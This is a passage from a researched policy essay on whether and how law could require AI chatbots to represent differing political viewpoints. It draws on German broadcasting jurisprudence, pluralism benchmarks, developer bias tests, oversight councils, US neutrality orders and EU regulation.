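The lawyer Höppner (2025) argues in *Medienfreiheit in Zeiten KI-gestützter Manipulationsplattformen* that, because of generative AI, Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law requires a new balance in media regulation. The argument rests on the Constitutional Court's view that broadcasting freedom serves the formation of opinion and that the legislature must therefore organise broadcasting. The Court is unlikely to abandon this view, which the constitutional lawyer Christian von Coelln observes it has repeatedly confirmed. But the Court has never extended the legislature's duty to AI models. To do so, it would have to treat them as broadcasting or find a similar duty in the other freedoms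 that Article 5 protects.

If the Court took that step, it would most plausibly require the legislature to prevent any developer from gaining dominant power over opinion, and to act before it was too late. The legislature could choose the means, as it could in 1981. The Court's decisions of 2018 and 2021 suggest that it would regard well-funded public broadcasting as a large part of the solution. Because chatbots account for so little news use, a German parliament that imposed no balance duty today would almost certainly not violate the constitution.

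The European Convention requires even less. Bouché and colleagues note that the state's duty to guarantee pluralism does not extend to impossible or disproportionate burdens. The Strasbourg court has not required states to pay for alternative communication networks or given every citizen a right to appear in the media. In 1979 it mentioned the public's right to be "properly informed", but Bassini reports that the court dropped the word "properly" in later judgments. So users could hardly rely on the Convention to demand a balanced answer from a private company.

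A legislature may impose duties that it is not obliged to impose. A German law that required balance from a dominant developer's own chatbot would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, since Oster and Busch count protection against one-sided power over opinion among the aims that can justify restrictions. The law would have to make clear what it required of the developer and allow users to ask for only one side. A duty on every developer, however small, would be much harder to defend. The government could cite the freedom that the Strasbourg court gave Moldova in the NIT case, but the developer could reply that AI models do not depend on a limited number of frequencies and that its users can open a competing model in seconds.

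## What would a duty to represent viewpoints require of a model?

A one-sentence law could require AI developers to represent differing viewpoints, but nobody could obey or enforce it without knowing what a model has to do. France had a similar difficulty with broadcasting, where the regulator was still working out how to treat columnists decades after parliament imposed a pluralism duty on private channels. Computer scientists have defined pluralism for language models precisely enough to test, but they did so to improve the models, not to write law.

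### Three kinds of pluralism

Most of this research uses definitions that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

A model satisfies Overton pluralism if its response to a question includes every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

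Steerable pluralism requires a model's answer to faithfully reflect the perspective a user asks for, such as a political school or a particular value.

Distributional pluralism requires a model, across many answers, to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If the population is Germans and 30% of them oppose a tax, about 30% of the model's answers about the tax should oppose it too.

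Sorensen and colleagues found signs, in their own experiments and in others', that ordinary post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a fairly benign explanation. Before post-training, a model spreads different points over several answers, and afterwards it tends to combine them in one longer answer. Developers under an Overton duty would therefore be pushing their models in the direction post-training already takes them.

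### One question from 10,000 people

Suppose a country is debating how to tax the wealthy. Half the population wants an annual wealth tax, 30% want no new tax, 15% would rather tax land, and 5% would abolish income tax. A representative sample of 10,000 people each ask the same chatbot, once, what the government should do.

| Type of pluralism | What one user reads | Answers across the group | Users who meet the 5% view |
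|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | All four views | 10,000 answers with four views each | 10,000 |
| Distributional, one view per answer | One view, chosen at random | About 5,000, 3,000, 1,500 and 500 | About 500 |
| Steerable, everyone asks for their own view | The view they already hold | 5,000, 3,000, 1,500 and 500 | 500, who all hold it already |
| Steerable, nobody asks for a view | The model's default answer | Depends on the default | Possibly none |

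Under distributional pluralism, the model reproduces public opinion almost perfectly, but about 9,500 people never see the proposal to abolish income tax, and nobody sees two proposals side by side. A person would have to ask the same question 14 times to have a better than even chance of seeing the least common view.

When all 10,000 users ask the steerable model for their own view, it produces the same totals, but every user reads only what they already think, compared with about 3,650 under random distribution. An auditor who only counted the answers could not tell the two models apart.

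Overton pluralism gives every user the full range of views but leaves open how much space each view gets. Suppose a 400-word answer covers four proposals with 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% support. If each gets equal space, the proposal with 5% support takes up 100 words, a quarter of the text. If space is proportional to support, the proposals get 200, 120, 60 and 20 words. Twenty words are enough to name the least popular proposal, abolishing income tax, but hardly enough to argue for it.

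For a single open question, only Overton pluralism gives the kind of balance that a viewer of balanced television would recognise. The other two kinds have uses, but a law that required pluralism without specifying the kind would let a developer choose whichever was cheapest to implement.

### How researchers score coverage

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of Overton pluralism so far. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on politics, religion, work and family. Each participant wrote their own view on three of the questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented their view.

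An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of that answer was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions, so the maximum is 1.

On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (supported by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would score two sixths, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by their support, and the same answer would get about 0.66.

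The eight models averaged 0.39, with little difference between the best and the worst. Even when the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose only to 0.69, so someone who put each question to all eight would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints. This weakens the case that a choice of chatbots will secure external pluralism.

An answer that gives four camps a paragraph each may leave all of them feeling partly represented, at 3 out of 5, and would then score zero, so the scores do not mean that the models mention only 39% of views. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

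In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) avoided the cost of a survey by using about 1,200 discussions from the online forum Reddit. They broke the comments into single claims, grouped the claims, and checked how many groups a model's answer covered. Models covered fewer groups once the user revealed their own belief. A peer reviewer objected that most of the analysis recorded whether a view was present, not how common it was, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Using the method to enforce a law would first require a better sample of the public.

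A model can also raise its coverage score by producing more and more views, including some that nobody holds, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026. They would therefore also measure validity, the share of the views presented that people support. If a model answered the tax question with the four real proposals and four invented ones, its coverage would be perfect and its validity one half.

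Researchers usually measure distributional pluralism by comparing a model's choices with survey results. One common collection, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. The version used in *Demographic Pluralism (2026)* has 2,088 multiple-choice questions, each with answers from almost 14 countries on average. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge (2026)* extends the comparison to free text by relating a model's outputs to individual human responses, without a fixed list of opinions.

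One standard measure, total variation distance, adds up the differences between the model's shares and the public's and halves the sum. If a model answered the tax question in the proportions 50, 30, 20 and 0, the distance would be 0.05 out of a maximum of 1, which is close to a perfect match even though the model would never give the least common answer. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example and recommend a separate check for missing answers. They also show that a model can match a whole population while reversing the opinions of the groups within it.

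Developers probably have the technical means to cover more viewpoints. Earlier researchers used several models, each representing a community, and another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models (2026)* describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives by itself.

### What each broadcasting duty would become

Balance in every answer corresponds to Overton pluralism. A regulator could publish a set of questions with the main views on each, and require answers to meet minimum levels of coverage and validity. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI (2025)*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a test that needs no list of arguments. People from each side of a debate read the answer and say whether it fairly includes their perspective. Under this test, the developer should seek approval from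 as many of these readers as possible, and from the same percentage on each side.

This "maximum equal approval" is attractive because the people concerned judge the answer themselves. But a group that refuses to approve anything short of an endorsement could lower the level of approval that all the others have to match. Both tests are feasible for a fixed list of questions, but they can't establish that a model is balanced on the millions of other questions.

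Broadcasters may also balance their coverage over time. The closest equivalent for a model is distributional pluralism, which is easy to audit. If an auditor asked the tax question 10,000 times, a compliant model would argue for abolishing income tax roughly 455 to 545 times. But the duty would do almost nothing for a person who asks once. A developer could instead balance the answers each user receives over several weeks, but the chatbot would then have to keep a record of the political arguments it had shown that person, who would lose a lot of privacy for a modest gain in balance.

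A ban on suppressing any current of opinion, the core of the German basic standard, works much better. The model would have to state the case for every significant view on request, with similar care for each. An auditor could make the same request for each of the four tax proposals and ask each proposal's supporters to judge the result. Anthropic already has a similar goal. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the company trains Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a political view so accurately that people who hold it accept the description.

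Some models might fail to meet a duty to represent viewpoints. *POW (2025)* reports that most of the models it tested seemed unable to articulate the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. But the test used indirect tasks, so it may have measured which views models volunteer more than which they can articulate when asked directly. In the persuasion experiments of Chen and colleagues, no chatbot refused to argue its assigned side.

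Like all steerable pluralism, this duty doesn't help people who have never heard of a proposal, because they won't ask for it. A legislature could largely fix this by requiring the default answer to name the main alternatives. In the example, those 20 words about income tax would then be useful after all, since the 9,500 people who might otherwise have missed the proposal could ask for more.

Third-party airtime, the slots that some broadcasters must leave to independent suppliers, has no equivalent among the three kinds of pluralism. When a model argues like a trade union, the text is still the developer's. An equivalent duty for models would require a passage that the union wrote, or a prominent link to one. Compliance would be simple to check by looking for the passage or link. But people phrase questions in too many ways for the union to write a paragraph for each. An answer also has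 room for very few organisations, so somebody would have to choose among those that want to appear.

A right of reply fits worst, because people usually never find out that a chatbot has attacked them. The only workable part of it is a duty to correct. Someone who discovers a false statement about themselves could notify the developer, which would have to stop the model from repeating it. An auditor could check by asking the question again a month later, in several wordings. The developer could reach the people who read the original answer only if it had stored their conversations.

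The remaining requirement is accuracy, which the Moldovan code imposed on NIT along with balance. Journalists can check a model's factual claims, as they did in the EBU's study, and a regulator could set a maximum rate of serious errors. Accuracy deserves more weight for chatbots than it had in broadcasting, because the most persuasive models in the experiments also made many false claims. A regulator would still need separate rules for statements that nobody can verify yet, such as a forecast of next year's revenue from a new tax.

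### Facts, and views that few people hold

Critics have long complained that balance rules produce false balance. A broadcaster who invites one climate scientist and one person who denies that the climate is warming gives viewers a wrong picture of the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism carries this risk if the window of reasonable answers is badly defined. They suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they thought the models of 2024 were poor at this.

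Their own definition does not entirely solve the problem. Under it, a conclusively verified claim counts as correct, but if 30% of the population denies the claim, the denial counts as reasonable because a significant part of the population agrees with it. The definition permits additional restrictions from above, and a law would need one for such cases.

The tax question shows which statements a duty to represent viewpoints could cover. Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax in 1997, and a model should say so. Whether such taxes drive much capital abroad is an empirical question on which the evidence may be mixed, so the model should describe the evidence regardless of how public opinion is divided. Whether the country should have a wealth tax is partly a question of values, and public support is a reason to include a view only on that part. A single answer usually contains all three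 kinds of statement. A workable duty would therefore apply to each part of an answer rather than to the whole, which makes grading slower but avoids most false balance.

Deciding which views count is harder. If the law ignored views with less than 10% support, a model that left out the abolition of income tax would have perfect coverage. With a 5% threshold, its coverage would be three quarters. Weighting views by support makes the choice of threshold matter less, because the same omission reduces the score only to 0.95. But the weighted score hardly protects small minorities, which the German basic standard expressly includes. An answer could satisfy both concerns by naming every view above a low threshold and arguing at length only for the larger ones.

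National differences would multiply the work. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four that met their criteria for studies of Overton pluralism. All four treated a population as a whole, and none compared countries or regions. The international surveys behind the distributional tests offer fixed options, so they record how many Finns chose an answer but not which arguments Finns would expect to read. A Finnish regulator would therefore have to build its own test almost from scratch. That is feasible for 60 questions, and a media authority could easily afford a study the size of the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran.

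### Long answers, bland answers and one-sided requests

Overton pluralism requires long answers. If a model gives six views on gun control, each with its reasons, many people will stop reading before the end. Developers also face commercial pressure to keep answers short. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a May 2026 update to one of the models in ChatGPT reduced the number of "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". A duty to name the alternatives briefly and expand on request would conflict less with this pressure than a duty to argue for each of them.

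A developer might also comply by making answers vague, saying in a few sentences only that the issue is complex and people disagree. Tests of slant would not catch this, because such an answer favours no side. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant ratings that American partisans had given seven of the same models. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41, though with only seven models this could easily be chance. The two measures clearly differ, however, since OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions but partisans had ranked it among the most slanted models. A law that punished perceived slant could therefore reduce the range of views that users see.

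Another objection is that a duty to include the other side would make the model worse at an honest task when a user asks for only one. The duty should give way to an explicit request, but not to a hint. Someone who writes that he is a conservative and wonders what to make of the tax has not asked for half the arguments. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage of viewpoints falls in this situation. An auditor could measure the drop by asking the same open question with and without a stated belief and comparing the coverage of the two answers.

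### What developers already promise and test

OpenAI makes the same distinction between requests and hints. In the *Model Spec*, objectivity is a default that users can override, but OpenAI says that only explicit instructions do so, to keep the default from drifting unnoticed. *Intellectual freedom by design*, also from OpenAI, describes the aim on contested topics as helping users explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer. OpenAI last announced changes to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026, including a clarification of how models should treat false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to false balance because a question can contain an error that a merely polite answer would leave uncorrected.

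OpenAI's bias evaluation of October 2025 uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from five political angles. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side only, when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, the worst of which scored only 0.138. Emotionally charged questions from the left increased the models' bias more than those from the right.

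Of the faults OpenAI measures, only one-sided coverage corresponds to a duty to represent viewpoints. A model's overall score could improve because it stops voicing opinions, even if it still leaves out the land tax. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes, and it wrote the reference answers that guided the grading. The result shows how well its models meet OpenAI's own standard in the United States. OpenAI says early results indicate that the same faults occur elsewhere, but that does not establish which views an answer in Finnish should contain.

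*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), is Anthropic's most general description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic's more specific aims for political questions include balanced information, factual accuracy, and the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks for it. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before the American midterm elections, the company says that people who ask about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

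Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a wealth tax and one for an essay against it. A grading model checks whether both responses show the same depth and engagement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% in the first results from the automated version of the test (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026 newer Claude models had scored 95% and 96%, according to TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises*.

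These are good results for the ban on suppression where an issue has two sides, but they are little evidence of coverage. A model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, score 100%, and never mention land or income tax to anyone. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic also measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives. A high score on that measure is not clearly desirable when a user has asked for only one side.

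The two companies' tests therefore measure different things. OpenAI mainly examines how a model responds to a loaded question, while Anthropic examines whether it serves both sides equally well. A regulator could adopt parts of both, but would have to add a test of coverage, because neither company fully tests for it.

Outsiders also need to check whether developers keep their promises. OpenAI has published its own set of tests for compliance with the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval (2025)* describes an independent audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, and concludes that significant gaps remain between those rules and the models' behaviour. This kind of audit does not require the law to define balance, since the company has already done so, but a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

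### Could a machine do the grading?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so every large test relies on a model to do the grading. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well each participant would feel represented. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, which sounds good enough for a regulator to use.

The figure is less reassuring than it looks because Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so most of each ranking was bound to agree. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Gemini's average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other models. The researchers recommend the method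 for a first selection, not as a replacement for people.

Graders also disagree with one another. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to 250 of its prompts as a check on Claude's grading, the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed even though one sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. *Arbiters of Ambivalence (2025)* found that models that gave balanced answers to contested questions took definite positions on such questions when they acted as judges. A regulator could use a model to sort thousands of answers, but people with different opinions should decide the cases that lead to a penalty.

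The auditor must also test the product people use, including its standing instructions and web search, and not just the bare model. That product keeps changing. OpenAI announced five changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's fast models between January and May 2026. An annual audit would mostly describe models that people no longer use, so a regulator would need to repeat at least a short test after each significant update.

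With those precautions, an auditor could check whether a model refuses to present any listed view or treats it less fully than others, whether its default answers name the main alternatives, whether its coverage drops when users reveal their politics, and whether it repeats an error after a complaint. An audit could not certify that the answers people receive in private are balanced, or that a model covers every reasonable view on questions nobody thought to test. Even the feasible checks require lists of questions and views, and whoever writes those lists has considerable influence over what the model will say.

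## Who could decide what counts as balance without the state choosing opinions?

German constitutional law does not let a ministry write the list of questions and views needed to audit broadcasters for balance, though a ministry could do so quickly. The Federal Constitutional Court requires broadcasting to be both pluralistic and free from the state so that citizens can form their opinions freely. Like broadcasters, chatbots inform people about the government. If the finance minister's staff decided which objections to a wealth tax a model had to mention, they would be judging answers about their own policy.

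The state still has a role under this rule. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) describes the state's role in public broadcasting as a "structural responsibility". Parliament creates the broadcasters, sets the make-up of their councils and secures their funding, but politicians may not shape the programmes. By the same logic, parliament could require an AI developer to represent the main views and create a body to check this, but the government could not supply the list of views. Much would then depend on that body's members and powers.

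### A committee that could only advise

The Saarland's law on private broadcasting, which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down in 1981, provided for an advisory committee at each station to represent the public. It had at most 13 members. The state government, each party group in parliament and the Catholic and Protestant churches sent one member each. Parliament elected the rest after hearing from large groups in cultural, social and economic life. With three party groups, for example, politicians would have chosen 11 members of a full committee of 13.

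The judges objected that the law named only two social groups, the churches. A duty to listen to unnamed organisations did not guarantee any of them a seat, and the committee could have even fewer than 13 members.

The committee also had little power. It could watch for breaches of the law, report them to the station and the supervisory authority, discuss fundamental questions and advise on programmes, but it could not order the station to change a programme or penalise it for refusing. Two committee members sat on the company's supervisory board, but a large company could add seats and outvote them. The Court concluded that such a committee could not defend the public's interests against the company's. An AI developer's advisory committee would have the same two flaws if the developer chose its members and could ignore their advice.

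### How many politicians may sit on a council?

ZDF, a national public broadcaster, had the opposite problem. Its councils had real power, but too many of their members were politicians. The Television Council sets guidelines for programmes and elects the director, while the Administrative Council supervises the director's management. In 2009 the Administrative Council, whose members included several state premiers, refused to renew the contract of ZDF's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, although the director wanted to keep him. The governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg later asked the Court to review the rules on both councils.

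The Television Council had 77 members. The Court classed 34 of them, or 44%, as part of the state or close to it: 16 from the states, three from the federal government, 12 from political parties and three from local authorities. Electing a director required the votes of three fifths of all members, so these 34 could block any candidate if they voted together. The state premiers also selected 16 members who were meant to speak for various areas of society, so politicians had sent or chosen 50 of the 77.

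The Court limited people close to the state to one third of each council, so that there are at least two independent members for every politician. The same limit applies to committees, because they settle many decisions in advance. The Court counts someone as close to the state if they hold political power or compete for an office that confers it. That includes ministers, members of parliament, mayors and party delegates, but not members who come from universities or the courts, even though they hold public office.

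A government could get round such a limit by giving the other seats to its allies. The Court therefore denied governments any controlling influence over who fills those seats and told legislatures to keep leading party officials out of them. Council members must be free from instructions, and nobody may dismiss them without an important reason. The public must be able to find out who sits on each council and committee, what is on the agenda and, at least in substance, what they decided.

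These rules cannot stop members from meeting informally. At ZDF, party-political "circles of friends" prepared decisions in private. The judges conceded that the law could not effectively regulate these circles, but expected them to lose influence once fewer politicians sat on the councils.

One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the limit too generous, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the ruling, *Applications for judicial review filed against the ZDF State Treaty successful* (2014). He argued that people whom broadcasters should hold to account must not control the bodies that supervise broadcasters. He wanted no members of state governments on the Administrative Council and at most a few on the Television Council. The majority replied that politicians are also part of society and contribute their own perspectives. But a third of the members can still dominate a council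 if they vote together and the rest rarely agree, so Paulus's stricter rule seems the safer model for a new body. The states have since reduced the Television Council to 60 members. Governments and local authorities send 20 of them, the most that the judgment allows.

### What could a council for an AI developer do?

A German council for AI might have 30 members, including representatives of trade unions, employers, religious communities, consumer groups, scientists and journalists. The Court regards such people as advocates of the general public rather than of the groups that send them. A trade unionist on the council should therefore object when a model misstates the employers' case against a wealth tax.

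In the ZDF judgment, the Court admitted that associations never fully represent society. Some interests are hard to organise, and the largest association in each field tends to keep its seat permanently. People who would rather tax land than wealth may have no association that could claim a seat. The Court suggested that some seats might be opened to new applications each parliamentary term, and it left legislatures free to try other methods. A legislature could fill a third of the seats by lottery from the whole population.

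The council would need to see the developer's written rules for political answers, its standing instructions, its post-training guidelines and the results of its bias tests. It would hardly need the model's weights, because people can learn little from reading them.

The council's most important power would be to approve the questions and views for the audits. If a model repeatedly left out one of those views, the council could set a deadline for correction, publish the result and, as a last resort, ask a regulator to impose a fine, which the developer could challenge in court. The council should not be able to dictate wording, because it would then be editing the model's answers on subjects such as the wealth tax. Since its members would serve part-time, it would also need technical staff to test each major update.

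The case for requiring such a council is strongest for a dominant developer, because its position would resemble that of the sole private broadcaster in the German ruling of 1986.

National councils would work better than a single world council because the range of opinion differs between countries. Each council could supervise the instructions that a developer uses for that country and leave the underlying model alone. Five developers with separate councils in each of the 27 EU countries would need 135 councils. Sharing one council per country would be cheaper, but every assistant there would then work from the same list of views, and a view missing from the list might disappear from all of them. The list should therefore be a minimum to which each developer can add.

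Some governments would try to fill their council with loyalists. The EU could reduce this risk by making a council's orders binding only if its membership met common standards of independence, such as those in the ZDF judgment.

### Experiments with public input

Developers have already tried asking the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software divided the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers turned the statements that both groups supported into a set of principles.

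Anthropic then trained one model on these principles and another on the company's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, and the public's set put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of stereotypes in nine social categories, such as age and religion, and was about as capable as the other. The two models had similar results on a test of political opinions.

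This method finds rules that most people accept by setting aside the statements that divide them, but a balance duty is about those divisions. Americans in both groups could agree that a chatbot should be impartial without agreeing on which views of the wealth tax an impartial answer must include. The researchers also kept considerable influence, since they supplied the first statements, removed unsuitable ones and reworded the rest.

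The Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, addressed disagreement more directly. It asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should care about when responding to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which of the proposed values were wiser, and 89% considered the outcome fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. That is encouraging, although people may find it easier to agree on how to treat someone in distress than on how to describe a tax.

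In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to compare possible answers to sensitive questions, and found that their preferences mostly matched its *Model Spec*. OpenAI revised some passages where they differed, but refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because it feared mass political targeting. The refusal may well have been wise, but it means the participants had no more power than the Saarland's committee. The sample also averaged only about 50 people per country, far too few to establish which views a Finn should hear about.

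None of these experiments tested what would happen if the company had to follow the results. Political parties and lobby groups had little reason to organise their supporters for a trial, but they would have good reason to do so if votes determined what hundreds of millions of people read. Selecting participants by lot would protect a binding process from such campaigns better than open voting.

### How the US government defines neutrality

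In the United States, by contrast, the government has written the definition itself. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order defines a truth-seeking model as one that prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. It defines a neutral model as a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

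Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is the only dogma that the order names. Some of the order's complaints concern plain errors, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the order also counts as DEI the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Many Americans think systemic racism helps explain inequality in their country, and many others reject the idea. Under Overton pluralism, an answer about the causes of inequality should include both views, but a developer reading the order might think it safer to leave out the first.

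Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Brookings describes his position as the inverse of President Biden's, which stressed equity and protection against discrimination. The official view of what makes a model biased thus reversed within months of a change of president.

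The order applies more narrowly than its language suggests. It covers only what the government buys, and it says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It bans only deliberate partisan judgments, so a slant picked up from training data would not breach it. Vendors can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their standing instructions, specifications or test results.

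In December, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, followed with guidance that was milder still. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the definition of neutrality but dropped the words "such as DEI", and it set no test that a model must pass. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a technical description of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of tests with paired political questions. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

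One of the optional requests lets agencies ask whether a vendor has modified its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A developer that adjusted its model to meet a German balance duty might therefore have to explain the change to a US agency, under a president who regards some of the added views as dogma.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. But individual agencies can be stricter. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made a neutrality clause compulsory in new contracts for language models and extended it to subcontractors. The department can terminate a contract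 if the vendor does not comply.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would reach beyond government purchases. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply the ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies have led users to expect accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers a model towards an ideological aim. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by stating its aims openly, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

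The FTC thus treats neutrality as a claim that companies have made to their customers. This is easier to defend than a list of forbidden ideas, but it still requires officials to recognise an ideological aim. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts facts to correct "historical injustices". Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could also breach consumer law. A test of accuracy also gives little guidance on questions of value, such as whether a country should have a wealth tax.

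In the proposal, the FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that would force companies to deceive their customers. Its main example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction* notes that Colorado has already repealed and replaced the version that Trump attacked in his order. Arnold & Porter report that the FTC has similar concerns about the replacement.

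EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal because it would make the agency the judge of which answers are accurate enough. EFF also warned of "jawboning", in which officials use vague threats to get companies to change lawful speech without bringing a case. The FTC gave critics some reason for this concern when its chairman said in the announcement that the final policy should advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The public could comment until 31 July 2026, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

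### Political capture or private control?

The American measures show how a balance duty could go wrong, although they do not impose one. An official who can decide what counts as neutral can label the other side's opinions as bias while claiming to oppose all bias. Moldova could defend closing NIT only because the Strasbourg judges trusted its broadcasting council. American officials used the fairness doctrine against critical programmes. A duty for AI would be more tempting to misuse, because a single instruction to a developer could change the answers of a service with a billion users.

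Leaving the choice to companies is also dangerous. Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving an opinion, and a developer can rewrite its political rules overnight. The government can also influence private developers. The US government is a very large customer, and developers may find it cheaper to meet its conditions in every version of a model than to maintain a separate one for officials. A company that depends on federal contracts may also give in to informal pressure, which leaves no public decision to challenge in court. A statutory council that publishes its members, agendas and decisions would at least leave a record.

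Companies already control what their models say, whereas a government might never capture a balance duty, but capture would probably do more harm. Users who distrust one company can turn to a newspaper or to another company's model, even if the models are similar. A government that captured the duty could impose the same omission on every model at once, and it might do so just before an election to stay in office.

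A council with limits on its membership and powers would reduce this risk, but only where courts can enforce those limits. Even in Germany, which has a powerful constitutional court, the judgment that reduced politicians' share of seats on the councils of the broadcaster ZDF came about half a century after ZDF was founded. A balance duty would probably be worse than none in a country where the government controls the courts.

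Legislators could also limit the damage a captured council could do by allowing it to require additional views but never to order one removed. The council could force the government's case for its tax policy into every answer, but users could still read the case against it.

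## What rules short of a balance duty exist or have been proposed?

Suppose ChatGPT left the land tax out of every answer about taxing the wealthy, even though 15% of the population preferred that option. A balance duty would forbid the omission, but enforcing it would require a council or regulator that a government might capture. Europe already has several laws that reduce this danger because they don't define balance, but none of them clearly requires an assistant to mention the land tax.

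| Rules | Who has to comply | Would they cover the missing land tax? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer | Only as part of large-scale manipulation |
| EU Digital Services Act | The deployed service, if it is very large | Possibly, as a risk the company has to assess |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Very large online platforms | No |
| German rules on media intermediaries | The deployed service | No, they concern the treatment of news sources |
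| Council of Europe guidance | Nobody, it advises governments | Only through voluntary monitoring |

### The AI Act and the developer

The AI Act is the only binding law in the table that applies to developers as such. Since August 2025, a company that brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary names the largest sources, so an outsider can learn roughly where the text came from, but not how much of it leans left or right. Measuring that requires access to the documents themselves, which Ceron and colleagues had only because they chose open models.

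Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Brogi and Albanesi point out that the Act's recitals count harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content among these risks. A code of practice that most leading developers have signed adds the manipulation of large populations through persuasion or deception. If OpenAI trained a model to talk millions of people out of supporting a land tax, these duties could apply. They would be hard to apply to a model that merely left the land tax out of its answers, because every sentence in those answers could be true.

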